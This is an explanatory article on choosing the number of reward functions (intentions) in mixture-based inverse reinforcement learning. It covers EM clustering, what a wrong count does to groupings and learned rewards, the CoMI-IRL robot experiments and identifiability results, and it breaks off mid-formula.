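# Choosing the number of intentions in mixture-based reward learning

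## What is a mixture of intentions, and where does its number enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function scores what an agent does, for example by adding points for arriving on time and subtracting points for hitting another car. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL is useful where people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can write down what makes a performance good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field and its older counterpart in econometrics. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

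Many IRL methods assume a single goal behind all the recorded behaviour. Mixture-based reward learning instead assumes that a few reward functions, called intentions, produced it. Nobody recorded which intention produced which piece of behaviour, so an algorithm has to recover the rewards and the grouping together. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) uses K\* for the number of intentions that generated the data and K for the number a method assumes. Outside simulations nobody knows K\*, but most methods need a value of K before they can start.

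### From a reward to the probability of a demonstration

IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains its parts using the example of a driver. The state is everything relevant about the present moment, such as the car's speed, its lane and the positions of nearby cars. The actions are what the driver can do next. Transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each new state after each action (steering left on ice does not always move the car left). A discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions.

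To keep the search manageable, the early methods define the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. In a highway simulator often used in this literature, the features are speed, collisions and driving off the road. A careful driver's reward puts a large negative weight on collisions. Learning a reward then means finding the vector of weights, θ.

A reward does not yet say what the agent will do. For that one computes the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s: the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. A flawless agent would always take the action with the highest value, but real demonstrators slip, and under a flawless-agent model one slip can have probability zero. So IRL usually softens the choice. Under a soft-optimal, or Boltzmann, policy the probability of an action is

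$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q_\theta(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q_\theta(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

where σ is the temperature. Suppose left is worth one point more than right. At temperature 1 the agent goes left with probability 0.73, at temperature 2 with 0.62, and at temperature 0.5 with 0.88. As Rawat and Rust show, economists and machine-learning researchers reached this formula by different roads. The economists assume an agent who always picks the best action but sees things that the observer does not. In machine learning the agent has a direct taste for randomness. The probabilities come out the same.

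The likelihood of a demonstration under the reward θ is the product of the probabilities of all its actions. The transition probabilities belong in the product too, but they cancel when comparing rewards if they are the same whatever the agent wants. Maximum likelihood IRL looks for the θ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a five-by-five grid that has puddles in the middle and one recorded path, which takes a shortest route to the goal and avoids the puddles. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for bare ground, and it gives that path a probability of 0.1662. Other reward functions could also explain the path, and this ambiguity gets worse with several intentions.

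### Why one reward fits nobody

In a simple example, walkers meet three forks in a row. Half of them follow intention 1 and go left at each fork with probability 0.8. The other half follow intention 2 and go left with probability 0.3. Fitting one reward to all the walks gives a model that goes left 55% of the time, which matches neither group. About 27% of real walks go left three times, but the pooled model predicts 17%. About 18% go right three times, but the model predicts 9%. The model therefore predicts too many walks that mix left and right turns.

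Standard algorithms also fit an average when demonstrations are pooled. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient in maximum entropy IRL, a widely used variant, as the difference between the feature counts observed in the demonstrations and those expected under the current reward. The fit stops when the two agree. Pooled demonstrations supply only one set of observed counts, the average over all demonstrators. If half the drivers ram every car and half ram none, the fitted driver rams about half the cars.

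A mixture model keeps the groups apart. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, describes the idea as drawing each data point in two steps: first draw a group, with fixed probabilities, then draw the data point from that group's own distribution. The device is old. Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two bell curves to measurements of shore crabs in 1894. For demonstrations, the group is an intention with reward weights θ_k and the fixed probability is its mixture weight ρ_k, and the K mixture weights sum to one. The likelihood of N demonstrations ξ_1, …, ξ_N is

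$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \, p(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)$$

K is the upper limit of the sum and also determines the number of unknowns. The highway simulator uses six features (the three above and their negations), so a model with four intentions has 28 unknowns and a model with six has 42.

### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

Green traces most of the peculiar difficulties of mixtures to this product of sums. If somebody had labelled the demonstrations, each sum would collapse to a single term and the problem would fall apart into K ordinary IRL problems. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for missing data, puts probabilities in place of the missing labels and improves them in rounds. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply it like this:

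1. Choose K. Draw K mixture weights and K reward vectors at random.
2. For every demonstration and every intention, compute the responsibility, the posterior probability that this demonstration belongs to this intention:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \, p(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \, p(\xi_i \mid \theta_j)}$$

3. Set each intention's new mixture weight to its average responsibility over all N demonstrations.
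4. For each intention, solve one IRL problem on all the demonstrations, with demonstration i counting z_ik times. This gives the new θ_k.
5. Go back to step 2, for a number of rounds fixed in advance (ten in the 2011 experiments).

Step 4 takes most of the computation. It increases the likelihood by gradient ascent, and each small change in θ requires recomputing the action values with 100 passes of value iteration, the standard procedure for solving a decision process. This ascent runs K times per round. The temperature is fixed beforehand at a value equivalent to σ = 2 in the formula above.

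If a walker goes left, left, right at the forks, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under intention 1 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 under intention 2. With equal mixture weights, the responsibility of intention 1 is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67. In step 4, the algorithm therefore counts the walk as two-thirds of a demonstration for intention 1 and one-third for intention 2, instead of assigning the whole walk to one intention.

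We now add two more walks. Left, left, left has a responsibility of 0.95 for intention 1, and right, right, left has 0.18. The average over the three walks is 0.60, which becomes the new weight of intention 1. For simplicity, we assume that a reward can produce any probability of going left but has to use the same one at every fork. Step 4 is then a weighted count of left turns, which moves the probability of going left from 0.80 to 0.81 for intention 1 and from 0.30 to 0.45 for intention 2. The likelihood of the three walks together rises from 0.00230 to 0.00306. In the next round, the first walk's responsibility drops to about 0.62 because intention 2 now fits that walk better than before.

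Vroman, also the first author of the 2011 paper, says one advantage of EM is that every round raises the likelihood. One drawback is that EM can end on a local maximum, a point from which every small step lowers the likelihood even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Where it ends depends on the random start.

Her thesis tests whether separating the demonstrations helps in the highway simulator. One person gave three demonstrations in each of four styles: a safe driver, a "student" who avoids collisions but does not mind leaving the road, and two who hit every car, one staying on the road and one not caring whether it did. The learner then saw a demonstration by the student, computed its responsibilities, and acted on the average of the learned rewards weighted by them. Relative to the student's own policy, a single reward fitted to all twelve demonstrations lost 1.45 in value, and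 EM with maximum likelihood IRL lost 0.32. With six other reward learners in step 4, EM did worse than the single reward in four cases, losing between 1.50 and 1.78. So separating the demonstrations helps when the reward learner in step 4 is good at making them probable, and can hurt when it is not. The exact figures have little support because they come from one simulator and one test driver, though the 2011 paper also found that mixing the experts' data was harmful.

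### K goes in at the start and never changes

That experiment had four driving styles, and Vroman set K to 5. The 2011 version of the same test also had four styles but used a K of 6, and neither value was chosen from the data.

The algorithm could not have corrected it either. Its inputs are the demonstrations and the number of clusters, K. Step 2 fills a table with N rows and K columns, step 3 turns the columns into K mixture weights, and step 4 turns them into K reward vectors. No step adds, drops or merges columns. A superfluous intention's weight can shrink towards zero but never reach it, because a Boltzmann policy gives every available action a positive probability. Each intention therefore has a positive responsibility for every demonstration, and its weight is the average of those responsibilities.

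The problem statement in the 2011 paper is looser than the algorithm. It allows "K or fewer intentions", with more demonstrations than K and at least one demonstration from each intention. This is mathematically sensible. *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026), a paper in statistical theory, likewise uses the set of all mixtures with at most k components, and adds components of weight zero to any mixture that has fewer. On this reading, K is an upper bound, and someone who sets it higher than needed should find the extra intentions empty or redundant.

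The puddle world gives a small example of that. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues took twelve paths from two experts, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them, and set K to 5 "to allow some flexibility in clustering". EM returned five clusters. On inspection, they contained two distinct policies and three copies. That is a good result for the rewards, but it was people who worked out that five meant two, by looking at the clusters. With twelve paths on a grid of 25 cells this is easy. With noisy data the copies will not match exactly, and then somebody needs a rule for when two rewards count as the same. The algorithm has none. (What too large or too small a K does to the results is a question of its own.)

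Later methods keep K but change much else around this step. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation that reviews this line of work, researchers have used EM to sort students into types by their behaviour, and most multi-intention methods remain limited to discrete states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the intention change from step to step within a demonstration but still runs EM with soft responsibilities over K rewards. The deep generative methods that Mone and colleagues review replace the table of responsibilities with a neural network conditioned on a code with K fixed categories.

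### Why the best fit cannot choose K

We cannot choose K by running the algorithm for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on and keeping the value with the highest likelihood, because a larger model contains the smaller ones and can always fit the data at least as well.

The best fit with K intentions can be turned into a model with K + 1 that gives every demonstration the same probability. One way is to copy an intention, including its reward, and divide its mixture weight between the original and the copy. In the fork example, copying intention 1 would split its weight of 0.67 into two halves. Another way is to add an intention with an arbitrary reward and zero weight. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) describes both constructions for mixtures in general. The best fit with K + 1 intentions is therefore at least as good as the best fit with K. *Three Approaches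 to Probability Model Selection* (2013) states more generally that the maximised likelihood of nested models cannot fall, since it is a maximum over increasingly general models.

In practice the likelihood tends to rise a little even when another intention isn't needed. In the three walks, six of the nine turns go left, so the best single intention goes left with probability 2/3, which gives a likelihood of 0.00325. The likelihood rises to 0.00334 with two intentions, one that almost always goes left, with weight 0.12, and one that goes left with probability 0.62. The gain is less than three per cent and comes from one walk that happened to have no right turn, but a rule that maximizes the likelihood would still choose two intentions.

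The guarantee applies only to the best fits. After its first round, the two-intention EM run above had a likelihood of 0.00306, lower than a single intention reaches. An analyst who compares one run per K may therefore see the likelihood drop as K grows, but the drop shows only that a run stopped early or got stuck.

The maximum likelihood eventually stops rising as components are added. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, study maximum likelihood with no limit on the number of components. They cite an older bound by Lindsay, under which fitting n data points never requires more than n components, and they prove that for a large class of mixtures of bell curves the number is usually far smaller, of the order of log n. Beyond that number the likelihood stays flat rather than falling, so it has no peak that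 would identify K\*.

The copying trick also makes K\*, the number of intentions that generated the data, ambiguous, because every mixture of two intentions is also a mixture of three. Celeux and colleagues give the usual convention, which defines the true number as the smallest for which all components are distinct and all weights are positive. To estimate this number, a method needs something besides fit, such as a penalty for each extra parameter, a test on held-out demonstrations, or a prior over groupings.

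### Scoring a grouping

In simulations the experimenter knows which intention produced each demonstration and can check the recovered groups against the truth. Counting correctly labelled demonstrations is awkward, because an algorithm's cluster 1 need not be the experimenter's intention 1 and the two groupings may differ in size. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs. Let T be the number of pairs of demonstrations, A the number of pairs that share a group in the true grouping, B the number that share one in the recovered grouping, and S the number that share one in both. Then

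$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{(A+B)/2 - AB/T}$$

The term AB/T is the agreement expected by chance from groups of these sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

Suppose six demonstrations come from two intentions, three each, and a method with K = 3 recovers the first group whole but splits the second into a pair and a single. Of the 15 possible pairs of demonstrations, 6 share a true intention, 4 share a recovered cluster, and 4 share both. Chance alone would give 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6 pairs that share both, and the maximum is taken as 5, the average of 6 and 4. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6), or 0.71. A method that put all six demonstrations into one cluster would score 0, although it never separated two that belong together. The index compares definite groups, so a method that produces responsibilities must first assign each demonstration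 to its most probable intention, and an assignment with probability 0.67 then counts the same as one with 0.99. The index also does not measure the quality of the learned rewards, so a method can group every demonstration correctly and still learn a poor reward for each group.

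## What happens when the assumed number is wrong?

With too few intentions, an algorithm has to explain several aims with one reward. With too many, it spreads the demonstrations of one aim over several rewards, so each of those rewards is learned from less data. Neither error looks like a failure, because EM still finishes, the responsibilities still add up to one, and the output has the same form as it would with the right number.

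If the assumed number is too small, some clusters will combine demonstrations with different intentions. The reward fitted to such a cluster is a compromise between those intentions, as a single reward fitted to everybody would be, and more data only makes the estimate of that compromise more precise. Fitting by likelihood tends to merge intentions whose demonstrations look alike, even when the difference matters to the person using the result.

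Assuming too many intentions makes the estimate for each one less precise. Suppose 40 walkers share one intention and go left with probability 0.8 at each of three forks. Their 120 turns determine that probability with a standard error of about 0.037. If an algorithm divides them at random into four clusters of ten, each cluster has 30 turns and the standard error doubles to about 0.073. EM, however, doesn't divide them at random. It groups together the walks that happened to contain few right turns, so the four estimated rewards differ more than they would under a random division, and an analyst could easily mistake them for four kinds of walker.

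### How the error reaches behaviour

The apprentice that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues built in 2011 does not pick the most probable intention behind a new demonstration. As in the highway test, it acts on the weighted average of the cluster rewards,

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\theta_k \mid \xi_{\text{new}})\, r_{\theta_k}(s,a)$$

The averaging is well justified because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. The policy with the highest expected value across K uncertain rewards is therefore also the best policy for their average. This assumes that the right reward is among the K.

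Suppose a careful driver's reward subtracts 4 points for leaving the road, and a student driver's subtracts nothing. If each has a separate cluster and a new demonstration has a 95% probability of belonging to the careful one, the average penalty is 3.8 points, and the apprentice stays on the road. If K is too small and the two drivers share a cluster, the fitted penalty falls in between, say at 1.5 points. The apprentice can then be certain that the new driver belongs to this cluster and still cut across the grass whenever that gains more than 1.5 points. Watching the driver for longer will not help, because none of the learned rewards matches his.

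Averaging does less harm when K is too large. If the careful drivers end up in two clusters with penalties of 5 and 3, and the new demonstration fits both equally well, the average is again −4. Small clusters are the main danger, because their weights can become very large. If a few demonstrations always take the best action under some reward, multiplying all of that reward's weights by ten makes those demonstrations more probable, so only the limit on gradient steps stops the weights from growing. Such a cluster might end up with a bonus of 40 for leaving the road. It would then outweigh the careful drivers at a posterior probability of only 0.1, since 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 40 = +0.4.

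### Why a fixed count is costly in real domains

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had surveillance in mind as one use. In a train station, some people buy tickets and go to their trains, and others wait where arriving passengers will see them. A surveillance system should learn these common intentions and notice behaviour that looks threatening. Recordings are plentiful, but they have no labels showing how many intentions there are.

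An important intention may also be rare. Suppose that two of 500 recordings show a threat, and that giving them their own reward would raise the log likelihood by 10 each, or 20 in total. If splitting 400 commuters into those who hurry and those who stroll raises it by only 0.2 each, the total gain is 80, so fitting by maximum likelihood will use the next cluster to split the commuters. An analyst who wants a separate cluster for the threat may therefore need a K well above the number of intentions that seem worth naming.

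New demonstrators cause a different problem. The posterior probabilities sum to one over the K known intentions, with no option for "none of these", so the model assigns someone whose aim was absent from the training data to the existing clusters, sometimes with high confidence. For example, the model in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* sorts students into types, and next year's class may well include a type that this year's did not.

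Once somebody notices the new type, K must increase. The networks in the deep generative methods are built around K, so adding a behaviour means retraining everything. In *CoMI-IRL*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) make this one of their main criticisms of methods that group demonstrations and learn rewards in one process. They add that when such a method performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the grouping or the reward learning failed.

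### An experiment with deliberately wrong numbers

Mone and colleagues also measured the effect of a wrong K. The first version of their work used three simulated robots and three random seeds, and the later, behaviour-first version used five of each. Reacher, a two-jointed arm, moves its tip to one of six targets. Pusher, a four-jointed arm, pushes a cylinder to one of six places. Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah are legged robots that run forwards, run backwards or keep their balance. So K\* is 6 for the arms and 3 for the legged robots. The researchers trained an expert policy for each behaviour and recorded 100 demonstrations.

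Their main comparison is Ess-InfoGAIL (Fu et al., 2023), which builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from behaviour produced by a second network, and trains the second network to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As *InfoGAIL* (2017) explains, this yields a policy without estimating the reward directly or solving a full reinforcement learning problem within each learning step. The InfoGAIL family adds a code with K categories. The policy receives a category as an extra input, and training rewards behaviour that makes the category recognisable. Ess-InfoGAIL also needs a few labelled demonstrations of each behaviour to match categories to behaviours.

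Mone and colleagues ran the method with K = 3, 6 and 12. The table gives its adjusted Rand index on two robots. For comparison, the rows marked "clean" show the score a method would get if its only errors were merging whole groups in pairs or splitting each group into equal parts.

| | K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher (K\* = 6), Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Pusher, clean | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
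| Hopper (K\* = 3), Ess-InfoGAIL | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Hopper, clean | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

At K = 12, the scores are about half of what they would be if the surplus categories had only divided the true groups. The surplus categories therefore also mixed demonstrations from different groups.

The score of 0.69 for Pusher at K = 3 is suspicious, because three clusters cannot score more than 0.57 against six equal groups. Presumably the score covers only the three behaviours that kept their labels. If so, it does not reflect how the other 300 demonstrations were clustered, and the small gap between 0.69 and 0.78 is not evidence that assuming too few intentions does almost no harm.

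Errors in K rank differently when judged by the learned rewards. Mone and colleagues compare these with the true rewards using the EPIC distance, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 and ignores differences that cannot change the best behaviour, such as doubling every reward. On Hopper, Ess-InfoGAIL's distance was 0.70 at K = 3, 0.68 at K = 6 and 0.70 at K = 12. The grouping became much worse, but the rewards were about equally poor at every K. On HalfCheetah the distance rose with K, from 0.62 to 0.70 to 0.79. Of these three robots, only Pusher needs more than K = 3, and its distance was 0.76 at that setting, compared with 0.64 at the correct K and 0.65 at twice the correct K.

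A simpler baseline shows the same asymmetry, doing worse with too few clusters than with too many. It groups the raw trajectories with k-means, which also needs the number of clusters in advance, and then learns one reward per cluster with adversarial IRL, a method related to GAIL that, unlike GAIL, recovers a reward. On Pusher the distances were 0.43 for three clusters, 0.35 for six and 0.37 for twelve, and the last two do not differ significantly from the best method's 0.34. The Pusher behaviours are so distinct that k-means separates them perfectly when given the right number, six. Using twelve did little damage because k-means mostly split these groups into smaller ones that still contained a single behaviour, and with 100 demonstrations per behaviour, each cluster still had enough data.

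### What the label trick limits

Mone and colleagues produced the wrong counts in a way that weakens the evidence. To simulate too few intentions on the arms, they deleted the labelled demonstrations of three of the six behaviours and left the unlabelled data unchanged. To simulate too many, they duplicated the labelled demonstrations. Each run with a wrong K therefore also had different labels. At K = 12 on Pusher, copies of one demonstration represent two categories, so the method must tell apart two identical things. Some of the fall to 0.33 may come from these contradictory labels. A user who sets K to 12 in the 2011 algorithm would not have this problem, because they supply no labels.

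The experiment also tests only large errors in the number of intentions. It halves, doubles or quadruples the true number, while an analyst with some knowledge of the domain is more likely to guess five or seven when the answer is six. Every behaviour has exactly 100 demonstrations, so no intention is rare. The experiment shows that a badly wrong K can ruin the grouping in a method of this kind, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a small error.

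### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

Mone and colleagues propose CoMI-IRL as a remedy. It first groups the demonstrations by how the behaviour looks and then learns the rewards, without being given the number of intentions, K, or any labels.

1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads the states and actions of a demonstration and turns them into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers scaled to length one.
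2. Contrastive training shapes the embeddings. The network reads each demonstration twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and learns to place the two readings close together and the other demonstrations further away. If e_i and e_i′ are the two readings of demonstration i, the basic loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(e_i \cdot e_i' / c)}{\sum_{j} \exp(e_i \cdot e_j' / c)}$$

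   where the sum runs over the demonstrations in the batch and c is a constant. Further terms pull short segments of a demonstration towards the whole and towards each other.
3. The method links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. It strengthens a link when the robot's state responds to its actions in a similar way in both demonstrations, and weakens it otherwise.
4. If the resulting graph falls apart into separate islands, each island of sufficient size becomes a cluster. If the graph hangs together, an algorithm called Leiden looks for communities, sets of demonstrations with many links among themselves and few to the rest.
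5. For each cluster, the method solves one ordinary IRL problem.

The loss in step 2 does not use rewards. It pushes every pair of demonstrations apart, even two of the same behaviour. The method relies on the network still giving similar embeddings to similar inputs, and the segment terms help with this. On Reacher, the adjusted Rand index was 0.26 with the basic loss alone and 0.62 with all the terms.

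On Pusher, CoMI-IRL found six clusters and grouped every demonstration correctly. On Walker2D, it found three clusters in two of the first version's three runs and a small fourth cluster in the other. Its average index on Walker2D was 0.77, while Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 even with the correct K.

Mone and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method that infers the number of clusters while it learns the rewards. The full version would have taken about 19 days to run ten iterations on Reacher, so they used a variant that skips the planning. It put nearly everything into one cluster on both arms and on Hopper. On Walker2D it found 3.8 clusters on average, close to the true three, but its groupings were barely better than random, with an index of 0.04. Because the variant has no planning and treats each step as a data point, its failure is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general.

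The separation also lets users add behaviours later. Mone and colleagues withheld half of the behaviours on the arms and one of three on the legged robots, ran CoMI-IRL, and then supplied the rest. The method adjusts the encoder with a penalty for moving the old embeddings, finds the old clusters again, and starts new clusters for demonstrations that lie too far from all of them. Only the new clusters need new rewards. On Pusher, the number of clusters rose correctly from three to six, but on each of the three legged robots the single new behaviour was split into two or three clusters. Because one of these clusters on Walker2D contained little data, the policy trained on it had more erratic results than the policy trained on the large one.

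### Twelve clusters for six targets

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters where Mone and colleagues had trained six policies. Its adjusted Rand index was only 0.63, but nearly all of the lost score comes from splitting the groups, since dividing each of six groups of 100 exactly in half would give 0.62.

The halves corresponded to different arm postures. An arm with two joints can usually reach a point with the elbow bent either way. For every target, one cluster contained the elbow-down demonstrations and another contained the elbow-up ones. For the first target, the average elbow angles were −0.92 and +1.96 radians. Each policy trained on a single cluster kept to that cluster's posture. Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6 learned one policy per target. For most targets this policy settled on a single posture, and for one target it varied widely between seeds.

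Whether twelve is a mistake depends on what the number is supposed to count. If it counts ways of behaving, twelve describes the data well, and better than the six the experimenters had in mind. Twelve was also useful for imitation. In the first version, CoMI-IRL's policies earned about 95% of the expert's reward on Reacher, while Ess-InfoGAIL's earned 45% with K = 6.

If an intention means a reward function, twelve is the wrong number, because Mone and colleagues know that six rewards produced the demonstrations. Rewards learned from single CoMI-IRL clusters were at a distance of 0.71 from the true ones, and Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6 did significantly better at 0.62. This makes sense because a cluster that only shows the elbow up provides no evidence that reaching the target with the elbow down is just as good. When Mone and colleagues combined the two CoMI-IRL rewards for each target by taking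 the higher value, the distance fell to 0.54, the best result on this robot. Combining Ess-InfoGAIL's clusters at K = 12 in the same way left the distance at 0.71, presumably because those clusters were not pure.

The clusters were suitable for learning six rewards, but someone had to know which ones belonged together, and CoMI-IRL has no step that determines this. Mone and colleagues suggest analysing the relations between clusters before learning the rewards, which might also reveal unnecessary splits. That analysis would still have to determine how many different intentions the clusters represent, which is the original problem.

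Whether extra clusters count as an error depends partly on interpretation. In the test with withheld behaviours, CoMI-IRL found six clusters for the first three Reacher targets and twelve for all six, and the researchers report that it identified K correctly. When it split one new behaviour on Hopper and HalfCheetah, they call the result oversegmentation. They had examined the elbows on Reacher and found a reason for the split. The extra clusters on the legged robots may have a reason too, such as a different leading leg, but nobody can tell without a similar inspection.

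Extra clusters also require more computation. Learning one reward for Reacher took about 14 minutes on a laptop, and the published total of 30 minutes assumes that all clusters run in parallel. Training the encoder and twelve clusters one after another would take about three hours, compared with 41 minutes for Ess-InfoGAIL with six categories.

### The settings that now decide the count

Mone and colleagues present CoMI-IRL as a method that works without knowing K. Users don't enter K themselves, but other settings determine it, some quite directly.

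The number of neighbours in the graph limits how many islands the method can find. The method checks for islands with 15, 30, 50 and 75 neighbours per demonstration. Every demonstration in an island must have all its neighbours in that island, so with 15 neighbours an island needs at least 16 members. The 600 Reacher demonstrations could therefore form up to 37 islands with 15 neighbours, but at most 11 with 50 and at most 7 with 75. The twelve clusters that reflect the split by elbow posture could appear only with 15 or 30 neighbours. An aim with fewer than 16 demonstrations can never form its own island. Mone and colleagues also expect the community search to become less reliable when some behaviours are more common than others.

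When there are no islands, as on Walker2D, the count depends on a parameter called the resolution, γ. Leiden looks for the grouping that maximises

$$Q_\gamma = \frac{1}{2W} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} \left[ w_{ij} - \gamma \frac{d_i d_j}{2W} \right]$$

where w_ij is the weight of the link between demonstrations i and j, d_i is the total weight of all links of i, and W is the total weight in the graph. The second term is the weight one would expect between i and j if the links were random. Two demonstrations add to the score when their link is stronger than γ times that expectation. A low γ makes large clusters pay off, and a high γ favours many small ones. Choosing γ is thus another way of choosing the number of clusters.

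CoMI-IRL chooses the most stable grouping. It tries 13 resolutions between 0.01 and 2 with various numbers of neighbours, compares each grouping with those from nearby settings using the adjusted Rand index, and keeps the one that changes least. This is better than picking a value by hand, but a grouping can be stable for uninteresting reasons. At a very low resolution, everything falls into a single cluster and stays there when the settings change slightly. Stability also doesn't measure whether the groups have different rewards. If a two-joint arm has two postures, grouping by posture will be as stable as grouping by target.

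The embedding has even more influence. Mone and colleagues applied the same kind of graph clustering to the raw Reacher trajectories and to their learned embeddings. The clustering found two clusters in the raw trajectories, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.00, and twelve in the embeddings. The true number was six. They tuned the encoder's learning rate, batch size and some input settings separately for each robot. Researchers can check such choices against the known groups in a simulation, but not in recordings of real drivers or students.

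The method takes the number of clusters as an explicit input again when new behaviours arrive. After adjusting the encoder, it recovers the old clusters by favouring settings that produce exactly as many clusters as before, so any mistake in the first count carries over to the next round.

All these settings concern similarity of behaviour, which CoMI-IRL uses as a substitute for having the same reward. In Reacher, however, one reward can produce two kinds of behaviour. Two different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, and a method that looks only at behaviour cannot then tell them apart. Mone and colleagues have so far tested the approach only on simulated robots, and they expect the differences in real data to be subtler.

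## Can demonstrations reveal the number at all?

An attempt to find K can fail because there are too few demonstrations, or because they are of a kind that could not determine K however many were collected. To isolate the second problem, suppose an analyst has unlimited demonstrators and so knows the exact probability of every possible recording. If two different mixtures produce the same distribution over recordings, even this analyst cannot choose between them. A model is identifiable if no two different mixtures produce the same distribution.

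### One choice, repeated

If half of a population goes left at a fork with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, about 50% of the choices will be left when everyone passes the fork once. A single group that goes left half the time would produce the same data, so these choices can't show whether there are one or two groups. Observing more people would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

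If everyone passes twice, a person's two choices agree 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in either group. In a single group at 0.5, they would agree 50% of the time. Two choices per person therefore rule out a single group.

Two choices per person do not determine which two groups there are. Suppose instead that 61% of people (exactly 25/41) go left with probability 0.82 and the rest never go left. In both populations, 41% of people go left twice, 41% go right twice, and 18% do one of each. A third choice distinguishes the populations, because 36.5% of people go left three times in the first and only 33.6% in the second.

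In general, each person must pass the fork at least 2K − 1 times for the demonstrations to identify a mixture of K groups. Someone who passes it N times goes left between 0 and N times, which gives N + 1 frequencies. These sum to one, so N of them are free. The mixture has K probabilities of going left and K − 1 free weights, or 2K − 1 unknowns, and N has to be at least that large. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives this counting argument and credits Henry Teicher with the proof that 2K − 1 choices are also enough. With fewer choices, the likelihood has a ridge of almost equally good solutions instead of a single peak.

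Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, extend the rule from left-or-right choices to observations of any kind. They show that 2K − 1 observations per person always suffice, and that for every K there is some mixture for which 2K − 2 do not. But their definition of identifiable only rules out other mixtures with K or fewer groups, so meeting it is not enough to find K. In the fork example, a population in which 32% always go left, 32% always go right and 36% toss a coin gives exactly the same frequencies for three choices as the original two groups. Three choices per person therefore identify the two groups only if we already know there are no more than two.

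A fourth choice removes this problem. Let p be a person's probability of going left. The expression (p − 0.9)²(p − 0.1)² is never negative, and it is zero only when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Its expansion contains powers of p up to p⁴. The population average of pᵏ is the chance that k choices by the same person all go left, so four choices per person determine the average of the whole expression. That average is zero in the original population, so it is also zero in any population with the same four-choice frequencies, and everyone in such a population must be at 0.9 or 0.1. The same argument works for K groups with 2K choices, so one choice more than the classical number, 2K − 1, rules out alternative populations with any number of groups.

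Real demonstrators make different choices in different places, which usually helps reveal the number of groups. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) finds the same threshold of 2K − 1 for a series of different two-way forks, provided that no two groups behave alike at any fork. Most mixtures need far fewer forks. For a related model of test results, *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) proves a bound that grows only with the logarithm of K. With 16 groups and two options per item, this bound requires 9 items, while the classical rule requires 31. The bound is generic, meaning that it can fail for a negligible set of exceptional parameter values. Passing the same fork repeatedly is such an exception, because every passage tests the same probability.

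More options per choice also help. Vandermeulen and Scott cite a 2009 result that three observations per person are enough if no group's distribution is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. At most two groups can meet this condition when each choice has two options, but up to nine can when there are nine directions to move in.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations reveal at most each group's policy, which is the probability of every action in every state. But an intention is a reward, and many rewards lead to the same policy. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes two ways to change a reward without changing its soft-optimal policy.

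Rewards on different scales can produce the same behavior. The policy depends on action values divided by the temperature, so doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. Someone who values left two points more than right at temperature 2 behaves exactly like someone who values it one point more at temperature 1.

The other is potential shaping. Assign an arbitrary number v(s) to every state and replace the reward r by

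$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

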